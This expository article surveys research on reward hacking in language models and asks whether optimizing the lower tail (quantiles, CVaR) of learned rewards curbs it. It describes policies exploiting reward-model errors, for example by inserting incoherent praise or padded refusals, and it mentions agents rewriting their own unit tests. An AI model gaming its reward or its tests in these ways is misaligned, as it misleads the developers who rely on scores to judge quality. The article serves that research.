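# Does optimizing the lower tail of a learned reward curb or redirect reward hacking?

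## What are reward hacking and lower-tail optimization?

Reward hacking happens when an AI system raises the score it is trained to raise without improving what the score was meant to measure, or while making it worse. Language model developers face this problem because they have no formula for a good answer. Instead, they collect human or AI judgments, train a reward model to predict those judgments, and then adjust the language model (the "policy", in reinforcement learning terms) until its answers score well. The reward model only estimates the true reward, which is the quality developers actually want but can seldom observe directly. Where the estimate is too high, the policy can earn reward for bad answers.

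One proposed defence against reward hacking is to train the policy to maximize a low quantile of the scores, or the average of the worst scores (known as conditional value at risk, or CVaR), instead of the average of all scores. Developers hope that a measure based on the worst cases is harder to inflate than the overall average.

### From comparisons to a policy

Most reward models learn from comparisons in which a rater sees a prompt with two responses and picks one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of such choices. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The rater preferred the second answer. The label records that preference but not the reason for it. The second answer is more accurate,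 longer and more cautious, so the reward model has to learn from other pairs which of these qualities matter, and it may fail to.

The usual link between labels and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that a rater prefers response a to response b is

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

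Equal scores give each response a 50% probability of being chosen, while a lead of one point gives the higher-scored response 73% and a lead of two points gives it 88%. In practice, developers produce the scores by replacing the final output layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model so that its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt fits the data equally well, and a score of 7 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

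The policy then trains against the reward model, usually with this objective:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy, π_ref is a reference policy (typically the same language model before this stage of training), and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference. It is measured in nats and is zero when the two policies are identical. The second term of the objective is the KL penalty, and τ is the penalty per nat.

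An exact maximizer of this objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(r/τ). With τ at 1, overestimating a response's reward by three points gives it about twenty times the weight it should have relative to the others. A larger τ reduces this excess weight, but it also reduces the extra weight that better responses earn, because the penalty is the same whether a high reward reflects an error or real quality.

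Best-of-n has a similar effect without any training. It draws n responses from an unchanged policy and returns the one with the highest score. The divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. As n grows, the chosen response is more likely to have won because of an error in its score. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that, in models that control robots, selection with larger n increasingly favored candidates whose predicted scores were too optimistic. Choosing a candidate at random, with higher scores given better odds, helped only modestly at n = 75.

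### When the score and the true reward part

The term "reward hacking" covers several mechanisms. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, distinguishes exploiting a learned reward from exploiting test suites, manipulating the environment in which code runs, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. Lower-tail optimization of a learned reward is meant to address only the first of these, so other problems, such as an agent rewriting its own unit tests, need other remedies.

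*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes reward hacking to compression. The reward reduces human aims, which have many dimensions, to a single number, so very different behaviours can receive the same score. Early in training, high scores go along with real quality. Strong optimization then moves the policy toward kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data, where surface features such as length or deference dominate the score.

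*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking more strictly. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a fair proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. A policy that maximized average speed made its cars block the highway on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. In the paper's language-model experiment, optimization without a penalty lowered the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16.

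Overoptimization is a narrower notion. It begins at the point after which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward falls. A policy can be well past that point and still be better than the one it started from, so it can be overoptimized without meeting the definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. This turning point does not always occur. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible courses for the true reward as selection gets stronger: it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the outset. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds reward hacking on some datasets and none on others. An experiment on a defence is therefore informative only where the true reward would have fallen without the defence.

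### The gold-model experiments

Measuring the fall directly would take an enormous number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimized policies against the smaller models, and tracked the gold score throughout.

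The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the curve for best-of-n followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and the curve for reinforcement learning followed d(α − β log d), where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. In the best-of-n formula the peak lies at d = α/2β, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons moved the peak upward. A larger policy did not overoptimize any sooner: policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

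Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in true reward to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, and this explanation matters for any defence. For instance, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Independent, normally distributed noise added to the true reward could not cause such a decline. Selecting for high scores would select partly for noise, in proportion to its share of the variance, but the true reward would still rise. If the noise varied as much as the true reward, half of every gain in score would be a gain in true reward.

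Later work has kept the design and varied the parts. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, flipped 25% of the labels in some runs, since human raters agree with one another only about 60 to 75% of the time. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, small reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, up to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-n up to 8,192. They ask how far a given amount of data can carry a policy. In their mathematical model, where the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy can gain more than

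σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

over the reference. K is the KL budget, M the number of comparisons and p the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization has no information left to work with.

In the experiments of Aouad and colleagues, the highest gold score reached did grow roughly like √(log M). This growth is slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. For the smallest reward model, log M without the root fitted almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact curve. The bound also holds no matter how the policy turns the comparisons into a reward. Within that idealized model, then, a lower-tail objective might keep the gold score from falling after its peak, but it could not raise the peak above what the comparisons support.

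A gold model is itself an imperfect stand-in for the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a policy directly on theirs in the language-model setting, because they found that enough optimization could hack it too. Gao and colleagues give correlation between reward models as a reason their artificial setting might not carry over to the real one, and their method cannot measure the gap between what raters choose and what people actually want. If the gold model and the small model overrate the same response, the mistake counts as progress in the experiment. Aouad and colleagues took the two models from different families, which probably reduces this risk but can hardly remove it.

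### Quantiles and CVaR

For a random quantity Z and a level α between 0 and 1, the α-quantile is the smallest z for which Z ≤ z with probability at least α. This α is unrelated to the α in the curves above. CVaR at level α is the average of the worst fraction α of the distribution. It equals the mean at α = 1 and approaches the minimum as α shrinks.

If ten equally likely scores are 1, 3, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 10, their mean is 6.4. The 20% quantile is 3, because two of the ten scores are at or below 3. The CVaR at 0.2 is the average of 1 and 3, which is 2.

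| Scores | Mean | 20% quantile | CVaR at 0.2 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 6.4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| The 10 becomes 100 | 15.4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| The 1 becomes −50 | 1.3 | 3 | −23.5 | −50 |

Lower-tail objectives are attractive as a defence against reward hacking because an absurdly high score raises the mean but doesn't change the lower tail. Unlike CVaR, the quantile also ignores how bad the worst case is.

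Finding the worst cases by sorting is awkward inside an optimization, since the worst cases change whenever the policy does. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, working on investment portfolios, showed how to compute the quantile and optimize CVaR at the same time. For rewards the formula is

CVaR = max over η of η − E[(η − Z)+] / α

where (η − Z)+ is the amount by which Z falls short of the threshold η, or zero if it does not. With η = 3 in the example, only the score of 1 falls short, by 2. The average shortfall over ten scores is 0.2, dividing by α = 0.2 gives 1, and 3 − 1 = 2. Setting η at 2 or at 6 gives 1.5, so neither is the maximum. (Any threshold from 3 to 5 gives 2.)

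*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to language models. For each prompt, Z is the score of a response drawn from the policy, minus its KL penalty, and a small network learns the threshold η while the policy trains. Every response above the threshold earns the same credit, however high its score. The arithmetic would be the same if the ten numbers were ten raters' verdicts on one response, or ten reward models' scores for it, but a low tail would then mean something different.

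Lower-quantile optimization is easy to confuse with quantilizers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which presents work by Jessica Taylor, describes a quantilizer as picking at random from the top fraction, say the best 10%, of a trusted distribution of actions. This limits how hard the system searches for a high score, whereas lower-quantile optimization changes what counts as a high score without limiting the search. A quantilizer that uses the top 10% is guaranteed to choose no action more than ten times as often as the trusted distribution would, so its expected harm is at most ten times as large, even for harms that the score leaves out.

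### Curbing and redirecting

A defence curbs reward hacking if it raises the true reward at equal optimization pressure. Requiring equal pressure rules out defences that merely stop the policy earlier. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty did only that, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, although they warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a KL penalty lifted the final true reward from 9.16 to 16.81. The findings are compatible because Laidlaw and colleagues compared finished policies that had moved different distances.

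Two scoring rules are easy to compare under equal optimization pressure in best-of-n, because they can choose from the same n responses and the divergence depends only on n. In reinforcement learning, a fair comparison uses policies trained with the same algorithm to the same divergence. Gao and colleagues advise against using divergence to compare different methods, because reinforcement learning diverges much further than best-of-n for a similar gain.

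A defence redirects reward hacking if the errors that the policy exploits shift from disputed or uncertain ones to confident ones. A reward model, or an ensemble of reward models, is confidently wrong about a response when its score is far too high and its reported uncertainty is low. Detecting redirection requires collecting the bad responses that score well and checking how uncertain the reward model was about each, because a curve of the true reward doesn't show which kind of error the policy exploits.

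Lower-tail optimization can curb reward hacking and redirect it at the same time. Suppose that under the ordinary objective, 40 of every 100 responses are exploits, 30 of them disputed and 10 confident. Under a lower-tail objective, 15 are exploits, 2 of them disputed and 13 confident. If all the exploits are equally bad and the other responses equally good, the true reward has gone up, so the defence has curbed hacking. It has also redirected some of it, since confident exploits have risen from 10 to 13. If they had stayed at 10, the defence would have removed most of the disputed exploits without redirecting any hacking.

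## How does randomness in the environment differ from error in the reward model?

The average of the worst 10% of scores means different things depending on whether the scores vary because of environment randomness, the policy's own sampling, rater disagreement or reward-model error. A policy that hacks a learned reward exploits reward-model error, so a lower-tail objective can directly affect hacking only if the distribution of scores it uses includes that error.

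Environment randomness is chance in what happens after an action. A car that takes the same corner at the same speed may skid one day and not the next. Policy sampling is chance in which action the policy takes. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and draws one at random, so the same prompt can give different answers on different runs. Rater disagreement is variation between people's verdicts on the same response.

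Unlike randomness in the environment, reward-model error is fixed once training has finished. If the reward model scores a response 9 and the true reward is 3, the error is 6 every time that response comes up. A probability distribution over the error describes only uncertainty about its value, which researchers can estimate, for example, by training several reward models and measuring how far their scores differ.

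Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty by whether more data would reduce them. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks as data accumulate, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from variability that would remain even with perfect knowledge. Either kind can apply to the reward or to how the environment responds to actions.

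Uncertainty about reward-model error is epistemic, and environment randomness is aleatoric. Rater disagreement involves both. If 60% of raters prefer one response to another, asking 1,000 raters instead of 10 cuts the standard error of the estimated share from about 15 percentage points to about 1.5, but the other 40% still disagree.

Text generation normally has no environment randomness. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and appending a token can have only one result. Randomness enters when the model calls a search engine or waits for a user's reply. Otherwise, variation between runs comes mostly from the policy's sampling, and the remaining uncertainty about a finished response is in its reward. For example, the risk-conditioned fine-tuning of Liu, Wu and colleagues takes its tail over sampled responses, whose scores already include any reward model error. Much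 of the theory of lower-tail optimization comes from finance and robotics, where the main danger is an event in the environment, such as a fall in prices or a wheel slipping. For language models, the important question is whether the theory's guarantees also hold for errors in the reward.

### Two policies with the same lower tail

Suppose policy P has an equal chance of producing an outcome worth 10 or an outcome worth 0, and every reward model scores both correctly. Policy Q always produces the same outcome, which half of the reward models score 10 and the other half score 0. Both policies have a mean score of 5. Their CVaR at level 0.5, the average of the worst half, depends on which of these two sources of variation the distribution includes.

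| Source of the tail | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes and models pooled | 0 | 0 |
| Outcomes only | 0 | 5 |
| Models only | 5 | 0 |

Pooling puts the scores for every combination of outcome and model into one list. Half of P's scores are 0 because of the coin and half of Q's are 0 because the models disagree, so the worst half averages 0 in both cases. Taking the tail over outcomes only requires first averaging the models' scores for each outcome, which leaves P's outcomes at 10 and 0 but gives Q's single outcome a 5. Taking the tail over models only requires first averaging each model's scores over the outcomes, which gives P a 5 under every model but leaves Q's scores at 10 and 0.

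With more data, the estimate of Q's value would move to 10 or to 0, because raters could judge its outcome and show which models are right. P's next toss would remain unpredictable no matter how much data was collected.

The policies also differ under repeated use. Over 1,000 uses, P earns very close to 5 on average (the standard deviation of that average is 0.16), while Q earns 10 every time or 0 every time. Reward hacking resembles Q in this respect. If a reward model overrates a certain kind of answer and the policy has learned to give it, the bad answers don't average out.

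The law of total variance separates the two sources. If Z is the score and m is a reward model picked at random, then

Var(Z) = E[Var(Z | m)] + Var(E[Z | m])

The first term is the average spread within a model, and the second is the spread between the models' means. Both policies have a total of 25, which is 25 + 0 for P and 0 + 25 for Q.

Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, use an ensemble in nearly this way, estimating aleatoric uncertainty as the average of the members' predicted spreads and epistemic uncertainty as the variance of their means. They warn that a finite ensemble is not guaranteed to give meaningful uncertainty estimates on extreme inputs. This matters here because strong optimization moves a policy toward unusual responses. They also know of no explicit evidence that an ensemble's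 estimates stabilize as data accumulate.

The second term measures disagreement between reward models, so it does not capture errors that all the models share. Suppose a policy R always produces one outcome, every reward model scores it 10, and its true reward is 0. Both terms are then zero, and the CVaR is 10 at every level in all three rows of the table.

*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) proves that the CVaR of a pooled ensemble never exceeds the average of its members' CVaRs. For Q, the members' CVaRs are 10 and 0, which average 5, while the pooled CVaR is 0. For P, the average and the pooled CVaR are both 0. The gap measures how much of the pooled objective's caution comes from disagreement between members. The paper also shows that the gap is at most the average distance between a member's tail and the pooled tail, measured by how far probability would have to move to turn one into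 the other. For Q, that average distance is also 5, so the gap equals the bound.

### CVaR as a worst case over reweightings

CVaR has a second definition, known as its dual form, which makes its limits easier to see:

CVaR = min over w of E[w · Z], where 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α and E[w] = 1

Here w is a weight attached to each outcome. CVaR is the lowest expected value that can result from reweighting the assumed distribution, if no outcome may become more than 1/α times as likely as before. In the earlier example of ten equally likely scores, α = 0.2 allows each probability to rise from 0.1 to at most 0.5. The worst reweighting puts probability 0.5 on each of the two lowest scores, 1 and 3, so the expected value is their average, 2.

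The limit on w also limits the protection. At level 0.1, an outcome with an assumed probability of 0.001 can receive a weight of at most 0.01. An outcome with an assumed probability of zero receives no weight, however strict the level. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, conclude that when the estimated distribution is wrong, the true one may lie outside the set that CVaR guards against. Policy R is an example, because no reward model gives its outcome a low score and reweighting can't produce one.

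Within the permitted set, however, CVaR does guard against mistaken probabilities as well as bad luck. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) proved this for decisions that unfold over many steps in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*. In their model, an adversary can multiply the probability of each transition between states by some factor, as long as the product of these factors along any sequence of states does not exceed a budget η. The worst expected total cost the adversary can cause is exactly the CVaR of the total cost at level 1/η.

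With a budget of 10, for instance, the adversary can make one transition ten times as likely, or two transitions about 3.2 times as likely, but cannot make the worst transition ten times as likely at every step. A policy that optimizes CVaR at level 0.1 is therefore also the best policy against an adversary who can choose any errors in the transition probabilities within this budget. Chow and colleagues contrast this with an earlier equivalence in which the adversary can choose the worst case at every step, which leads to much more conservative behaviour.

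This guarantee does not extend to errors in the reward. The adversary can change how often the policy reaches each state, but the problem definition fixes the cost of being there. If a reward model rates some state 7 points too high, every sequence through that state contains the 7 extra points, and no change in the probabilities can remove them. Chow and colleagues note that their results extend to random costs, so a designer could include doubts about the reward in the distribution. The dual form would then apply to those doubts too, so the guarantee would require the true reward to be among the values the designer considered possible.

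The guarantee is almost trivial for ordinary text generation, because appending a token has only one possible result. That result already has probability 1, and the adversary cannot make impossible results possible, so it cannot change anything.

### A hazard with no recorded crash

Löhr and colleagues show how the zero-probability problem affects an agent in a simulated driving task on a small grid. The short route takes 8 steps and crosses three hazard cells. Each hazard cell causes a crash with probability 0.1, so about 27% of drives along this route end in a crash. A detour of 26 steps is always safe. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 8 for a crash, which ends the drive, and it gains 40 for reaching the goal. The short route has the higher expected reward, 20.4 against 14 for the detour.

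The agents could not practise on the road. They planned from a fixed record with 1,000 visits to every safe cell and between 1 and 50 visits to each hazard cell. Löhr and colleagues compared three agents:

- The average-reward agent estimated each cell's crash probability as the share of recorded visits that ended in a crash, and maximized the expected reward. Its crash rate was about 27%.
- The point-estimate CVaR agent used the same estimates but optimized CVaR at level 0.1. It drove into the hazard as long as the record contained no crash there.
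- The plausible-set agent kept a range of crash probabilities for each cell and optimized CVaR under the worst probabilities in those ranges. Its crash rate was 0% for every number of recorded visits.

The point-estimate CVaR agent fails because of how CVaR weights outcomes. Eight visits to a hazard cell produce no crash 43% of the time, and the estimated crash probability is then zero. In the dual form, CVaR at level 0.1 multiplies that probability by at most ten, so it stays zero.

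The plausible-set agent avoids this because its ranges (called credal sets) depend on the amount of evidence. It keeps every crash probability that makes the record at least 15% as likely as the best-fitting probability does. After k visits without a crash, the highest probability it keeps is 1 − 0.15^(1/k), or 0.85 after one visit, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty. While data are scarce, the agent takes the detour because a high crash probability is still plausible. Once the true probability is well established, it takes the detour because the worst 10% of drives on the short route all end in a crash. Taking the detour lowers expected reward by 6.4 points per drive.

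The results were similar on a larger map, where the short route crosses twelve hazard cells and about 13.5% of drives along it end in a crash. The point-estimate CVaR agent took the short route with up to 67 recorded visits per hazard cell. With 90 visits, it still crossed the hazard for 73% of the simulated records, and it was safe only with 167 or more. The plausible-set agent never crashed.

A simulated hospital triage task produced the same pattern. The task assigned its highest cost to sending a patient with sepsis home, and some septic patients had features that were rare in the training data. A classifier trained on the worst losses in each batch learned to avoid this mistake if the data contained some of these patients, but failed just as an ordinary classifier did if it contained none. With credal sets, the CVaR of the cost stayed between 6.4 and 6.9 as the number of such patients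 in the data varied from 0 to 120. The advantage over the ordinary classifier shrank as that number grew, with a CVaR of 6.7 against 10.2 for 6 patients and about 6.5 against 7.4 for 30.

The driving result depended on having plenty of data about the safe cells. Even after 1,000 visits without a crash, the plausible risks along the detour added up to 4.6%, and with far fewer visits the detour would have looked dangerous too. The result also depended on the designers listing a crash as a possible event in every cell, which kept a crash plausible where data was lacking. The agents knew the reward and were uncertain only about the crash probabilities. For a learned reward, the equivalent of listing a crash would be a set of reward models in which at least one gives an overrated response a low score.

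### Taking the tail over models

*Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) defines a CVaR that applies only to uncertainty about the model. The definition starts from a belief, a probability distribution over complete models of the task. For a given policy, each model predicts an expected return, which is the total reward averaged over the chance events in that model. The CVaR ranks the models by expected return and averages those returns over the worst fraction α of the belief. This is the "models only" row of the table, where P scores 5 because each model averages over P's coin, and Q scores 0.

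Eriksson and Dimitrakakis argue that this approach suits tasks such as autonomous driving, where the system is nearly deterministic and most of the uncertainty comes from missing information. Text generation fits that description even better. Their belief distribution covers both the reward function and the transitions, so doubt about the reward can lower a policy's value.

Their experiments provide little evidence about how well the objective works, though. In a simulated option-pricing task, the agent that optimized CVaR was overly cautious, and so was an agent with a different risk-averse objective at its mildest setting. Versions of the second agent with ten and a hundred times stronger risk aversion behaved much like an ordinary agent. Caution should grow with risk aversion, so something other than the objective probably influenced these results.

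Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, cover both sources with a single CVaR. Their agent starts with a belief over the possible transition probabilities and updates it as it acts. Its return depends on both chance and which probabilities are true. They extend the equivalence of Chow and colleagues to this setting by letting the adversary make bad transition models more likely in the initial belief and bad transitions more likely within each model. Both changes share a budget of 1/α. The method assumes a known reward function, so its guarantee again doesn't cover reward-model error.

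Uncertainty about the odds can make a long losing streak much more likely, as a betting game shows. The agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet up to 10 in each of six rounds. It doesn't know its chance of winning a round, but believes it is probably high, with a mean of 10/11. If the chance were exactly 10/11, six losses in a row would happen about once in 1.8 million games. Averaged over all the chances the agent considers possible, they happen about once in 54 games, because if the chance is low, it is low in every round.

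One planner replaced the belief with its mean and optimized CVaR at level 0.03, which is the average result in the worst 3% of games. It ended those games with nothing. The method that kept the belief averaged 9.98 in its worst 3% of games, in effect by declining to bet. Its average across all games was only 10.00, compared with 59.36 for a planner that maximized the average.

In a car-navigation task with unknown traffic, the gain in CVaR was larger and the drop in average return smaller. At level 0.03, the risk-averse method raised the CVaR from 5.6 to 23.5 and lowered the average return from 50.2 to 29.6. In both tasks, Rigter and colleagues drew each episode's true environment from the agent's own belief. This made the belief correct by construction, so the experiments could not test what happens when the true environment lies outside it.

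Offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset, comes closer to reward hacking. If the agent trains inside a learned model of the environment, it tends to choose actions for which the model wrongly predicts a high reward. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, propose risk aversion as the remedy. Their method trains an ensemble of networks to predict the next state and the reward. At each simulated step, it draws several candidates for the next state from the pooled ensemble, ranks them by estimated value, and continues from one of the worst. Where the dataset has few examples, the networks disagree and the worst candidates have very low estimated values, so the policy learns to stay near the data.

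In a simplified case with normal distributions, the two uncertainties combine into one number. Let σ_A be the spread that each network predicts, σ_E the spread between the networks' means, V the value of the average next state, and K the rate at which value changes with the state. At level 0.1,

CVaR ≈ V − 1.755 · |K| · √(σ_A² + σ_E²)

The formula uses only the sum of the two variances, so an action with predictable results but strong disagreement between the networks gets the same penalty as an action with variable results on which the networks agree, if the sums are equal.

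The experiments partly support the method. On robot benchmarks with no environment randomness, removing the risk-averse sampling made training diverge on several datasets and lowered scores on others. The sampling's benefit there must therefore come from caution about the learned model.

In a simulated currency exchange with a random rate, the method raised the CVaR at 0.1 from 31.4 to 64.0 and lowered the average from 99.7 to 78.8. A version with a single network instead of an ensemble reached a CVaR of 61.3, so nearly all of the gain came from caution about the exchange rate. On one noisy walking-robot task with data of mixed quality, the method scored 10.8, compared with 60.2 for a risk-neutral method that keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the dataset, much as a KL penalty does.

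### One risk level or two

Rigter and colleagues argue for treating ignorance and chance together, since a poor outcome is worth avoiding whichever one causes it. A single risk level is also simpler to set, and it covers cases where the two cause harm only in combination. Their example is a taxi route that is disastrous only when unexpectedly heavy traffic coincides with a run of red lights.

An experiment with a physical car provides some evidence for treating environmental randomness and model error together. Stachowicz and Levine trained a one-tenth-scale rally car with an ensemble of networks, each of which predicted a distribution of returns, and optimized the CVaR of the pooled distribution. The car reached speeds more than 10% higher than with earlier methods and had fewer than half as many failures during training. Their method also restricts the car to cautious actions at first and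 relaxes the limits as the networks become more confident, so pooling alone doesn't account for the result.

Rigter and colleagues mention adjusting the levels for the two sources separately as future work, which might matter if the estimate of either source is unreliable. Löhr and colleagues already use two parameters, one for the tail of the outcomes and one for the width of the plausible sets. Setting the outcome parameter to 1 gives an agent that values known chances at their average but still prepares for the worst plausible probabilities. Shrinking the sets to the best estimate instead gives the point-estimate CVaR agent that drove into the hazard.

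For learned rewards, separate levels seem the better choice. A developer whose model answers millions of prompts can accept P's kind of variation, because it averages out, and still want to avoid Q's. Pooling can also reduce the penalty for disagreement between models when outcomes already vary. In the formula above, if nothing else varies, a disagreement of 5 adds 5 to the combined spread. If the outcomes already vary by 12, the same disagreement raises the spread only from 12 to 13, so its penalty is a fifth as large. A language model's sampled responses can easily vary this much in quality.

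One way to avoid the problem is to take the lower tail of the reward models' scores for each response separately, then average over the responses the policy samples. This gives P a score of 5 and Q a score of 0, so the coin doesn't lower P's score, but the disagreement lowers Q's by the full 5 points.

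## Can the lower tail of a single reward model's scores reveal that model's errors?

Many developers train only one reward model, so they can't take the lower tail over several models. A single model normally gives each response one score, so the tail has to come from some other variation. Some methods take it over the policy's sampled responses. Others train the reward model to predict a distribution of ratings for each response, then favor responses whose lowest predicted ratings are still good. Neither distribution measures the gap between the score and the true reward, but the predicted ratings can still reveal an error if the training labels conflict about the responses that the policy would exploit.

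### Training on the lowest-scoring responses

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha et al., 2025) applies CVaR to the fine-tuning of language models from human feedback, to prevent toxic and negative text rather than reward hacking. In each training step, the policy continues a batch of prompts, a fixed reward model scores the continuations, and the policy updates only on those with the lowest scores. Training on the worst cases from the start would leave the policy with few good examples, so the method begins with the full batch and gradually shrinks the selection to the lowest-scoring fraction α.

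Each continuation in the batch has a different prompt, so the lowest scores tend to come from the hardest prompts, such as the opening of a hostile movie review. The tail therefore reflects both differences between prompts and randomness in the policy's sampling.

The effect was largest when the policy had to finish movie reviews on a positive note. With GPT-2, a model of 117 million parameters, the average sentiment score on the most negative prompts was −2.61 before tuning, −1.16 after ordinary training and −0.44 after risk-averse training. The size of the gain is uncertain because the last two figures average only three runs each, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51. On two toxicity tasks, where higher scores mean less toxic text, the averages rose from 1.69 to 2.06 and from 2.56 to 2.83. In a single run with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, the sentiment score rose from −1.51 to −1.11.

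One of the printed samples suggests that such a gain can come from positive words that make the review less coherent. The prompt called a movie awful and its plot stupid, then broke off at "The acting". The risk-averse policy continued with "was fantastic and I loved" and scored 0.69, while the ordinary policy's continuation scored −1.50. The task was to finish the review coherently, but a sentiment classifier can reward positive words even where they contradict the rest of the text.

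The other measures would hardly detect this. Chaudhary and colleagues measured the variety of the policy's words and its perplexity on real reviews, which is lower when the policy assigns those reviews a higher probability. This perplexity shows how well the policy still predicts human writing, not whether its own writing is coherent. It rose from 44.3 to 47.4 under risk-averse training. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average score from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. They did rule out one crude exploit, repeating a positive word such as "great".

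### A separate tail for each prompt

The risk-conditioned method of Liu and colleagues separates hard prompts from bad luck by sampling 32 responses to each prompt and taking the tail within that group. It ranks the responses by their regularized reward:

G(x, y) = r(x, y) − τ log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

The second term penalizes a response that is more likely under the policy than under the reference, and gives a bonus to one that is less likely. During training, each response above the learned threshold η raises η by one unit, and each response below it lowers η by 1/α − 1 units. At α = 0.2, each response below the threshold lowers η by 4 units, so η settles where a fifth of the responses fall below it.

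The policy update then gives each response the credit

u = η − (η − G)+ / α

apart from a small correction, which is needed because the KL penalty itself depends on the policy. With η = 5 and α = 0.2, a response with G = 4 earns 0, one with G = 3 earns −5, and every response above the threshold earns 5. The policy also receives α as an input, so a user can choose the risk level after training.

One task was to avoid harmful answers, as scored by a separately trained harmfulness model. For each test prompt, Liu and colleagues drew 64 responses and averaged the worst 13 scores to get the CVaR at 0.2. The fixed-level policies in the table use Chaudhary and colleagues' method.

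| Language model | Untuned | Fixed level 0.9 | Fixed level 0.1 | Risk-conditioned, at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | −2.83 | 5.57 | 8.48 | 8.54 |
| Pythia-2.8B | −2.78 | 5.62 | 8.53 | 8.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −2.70 | 5.68 | 8.59 | 8.68 |

Training at a low risk level clearly raised the low scores, but the scores hardly depend on the size of the language model. An 8-billion-parameter chat model can answer far more questions well than a 70-million-parameter one, so the harmfulness score must leave out most of what makes an answer good.

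These scores came from the same model that supplied the training reward. As a separate check, Liu and colleagues used Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter language model, to rate the safety of the 70-million-parameter policies' answers. Against the risk-conditioned policy, a policy trained only for level 0.2 won 56.4% of comparisons, and the best policy trained at a neighboring level won 41.5%. The training scores gave the same order, with 8.58 for the level-0.2 policy, 8.54 for the risk-conditioned policy and 8.48 for the neighboring-level policy, so these small differences carried over to another scorer. But Liu and colleagues didn't use Gemma 4 to compare these policies with one trained on the average reward, so the results can't show whether the tail objective led to more or less hacking than ordinary training. They acknowledge that optimizing a learned reward may produce hacking or superficial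 improvements.

Their sample answers include a possible case. One answer to a question about how to poison a boss was a refusal followed by a recommendation of "finding another way to get the job done without breaking any laws". It scored 2.75, while a shorter refusal that suggested consulting an expert scored 1.51. Neither answer is ideal, but it is hard to see why the longer one should count as safer.

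### Why the risk level drops out at the optimum

If the policy could give any probability to any response, the level α would make no difference to the best policy under the objective of Liu and colleagues. The policy that maximizes the ordinary objective multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/τ) / C, where C makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the regularized reward gives

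G = r − τ(r/τ − log C) = τ log C

for every response. The penalty exactly cancels the differences in score, so all responses have the same G and there is no lower tail to improve. CVaR equals the mean in this case. Under any other policy the mean of G is lower, and CVaR can never exceed the mean. The same policy is therefore the best one at every risk level.

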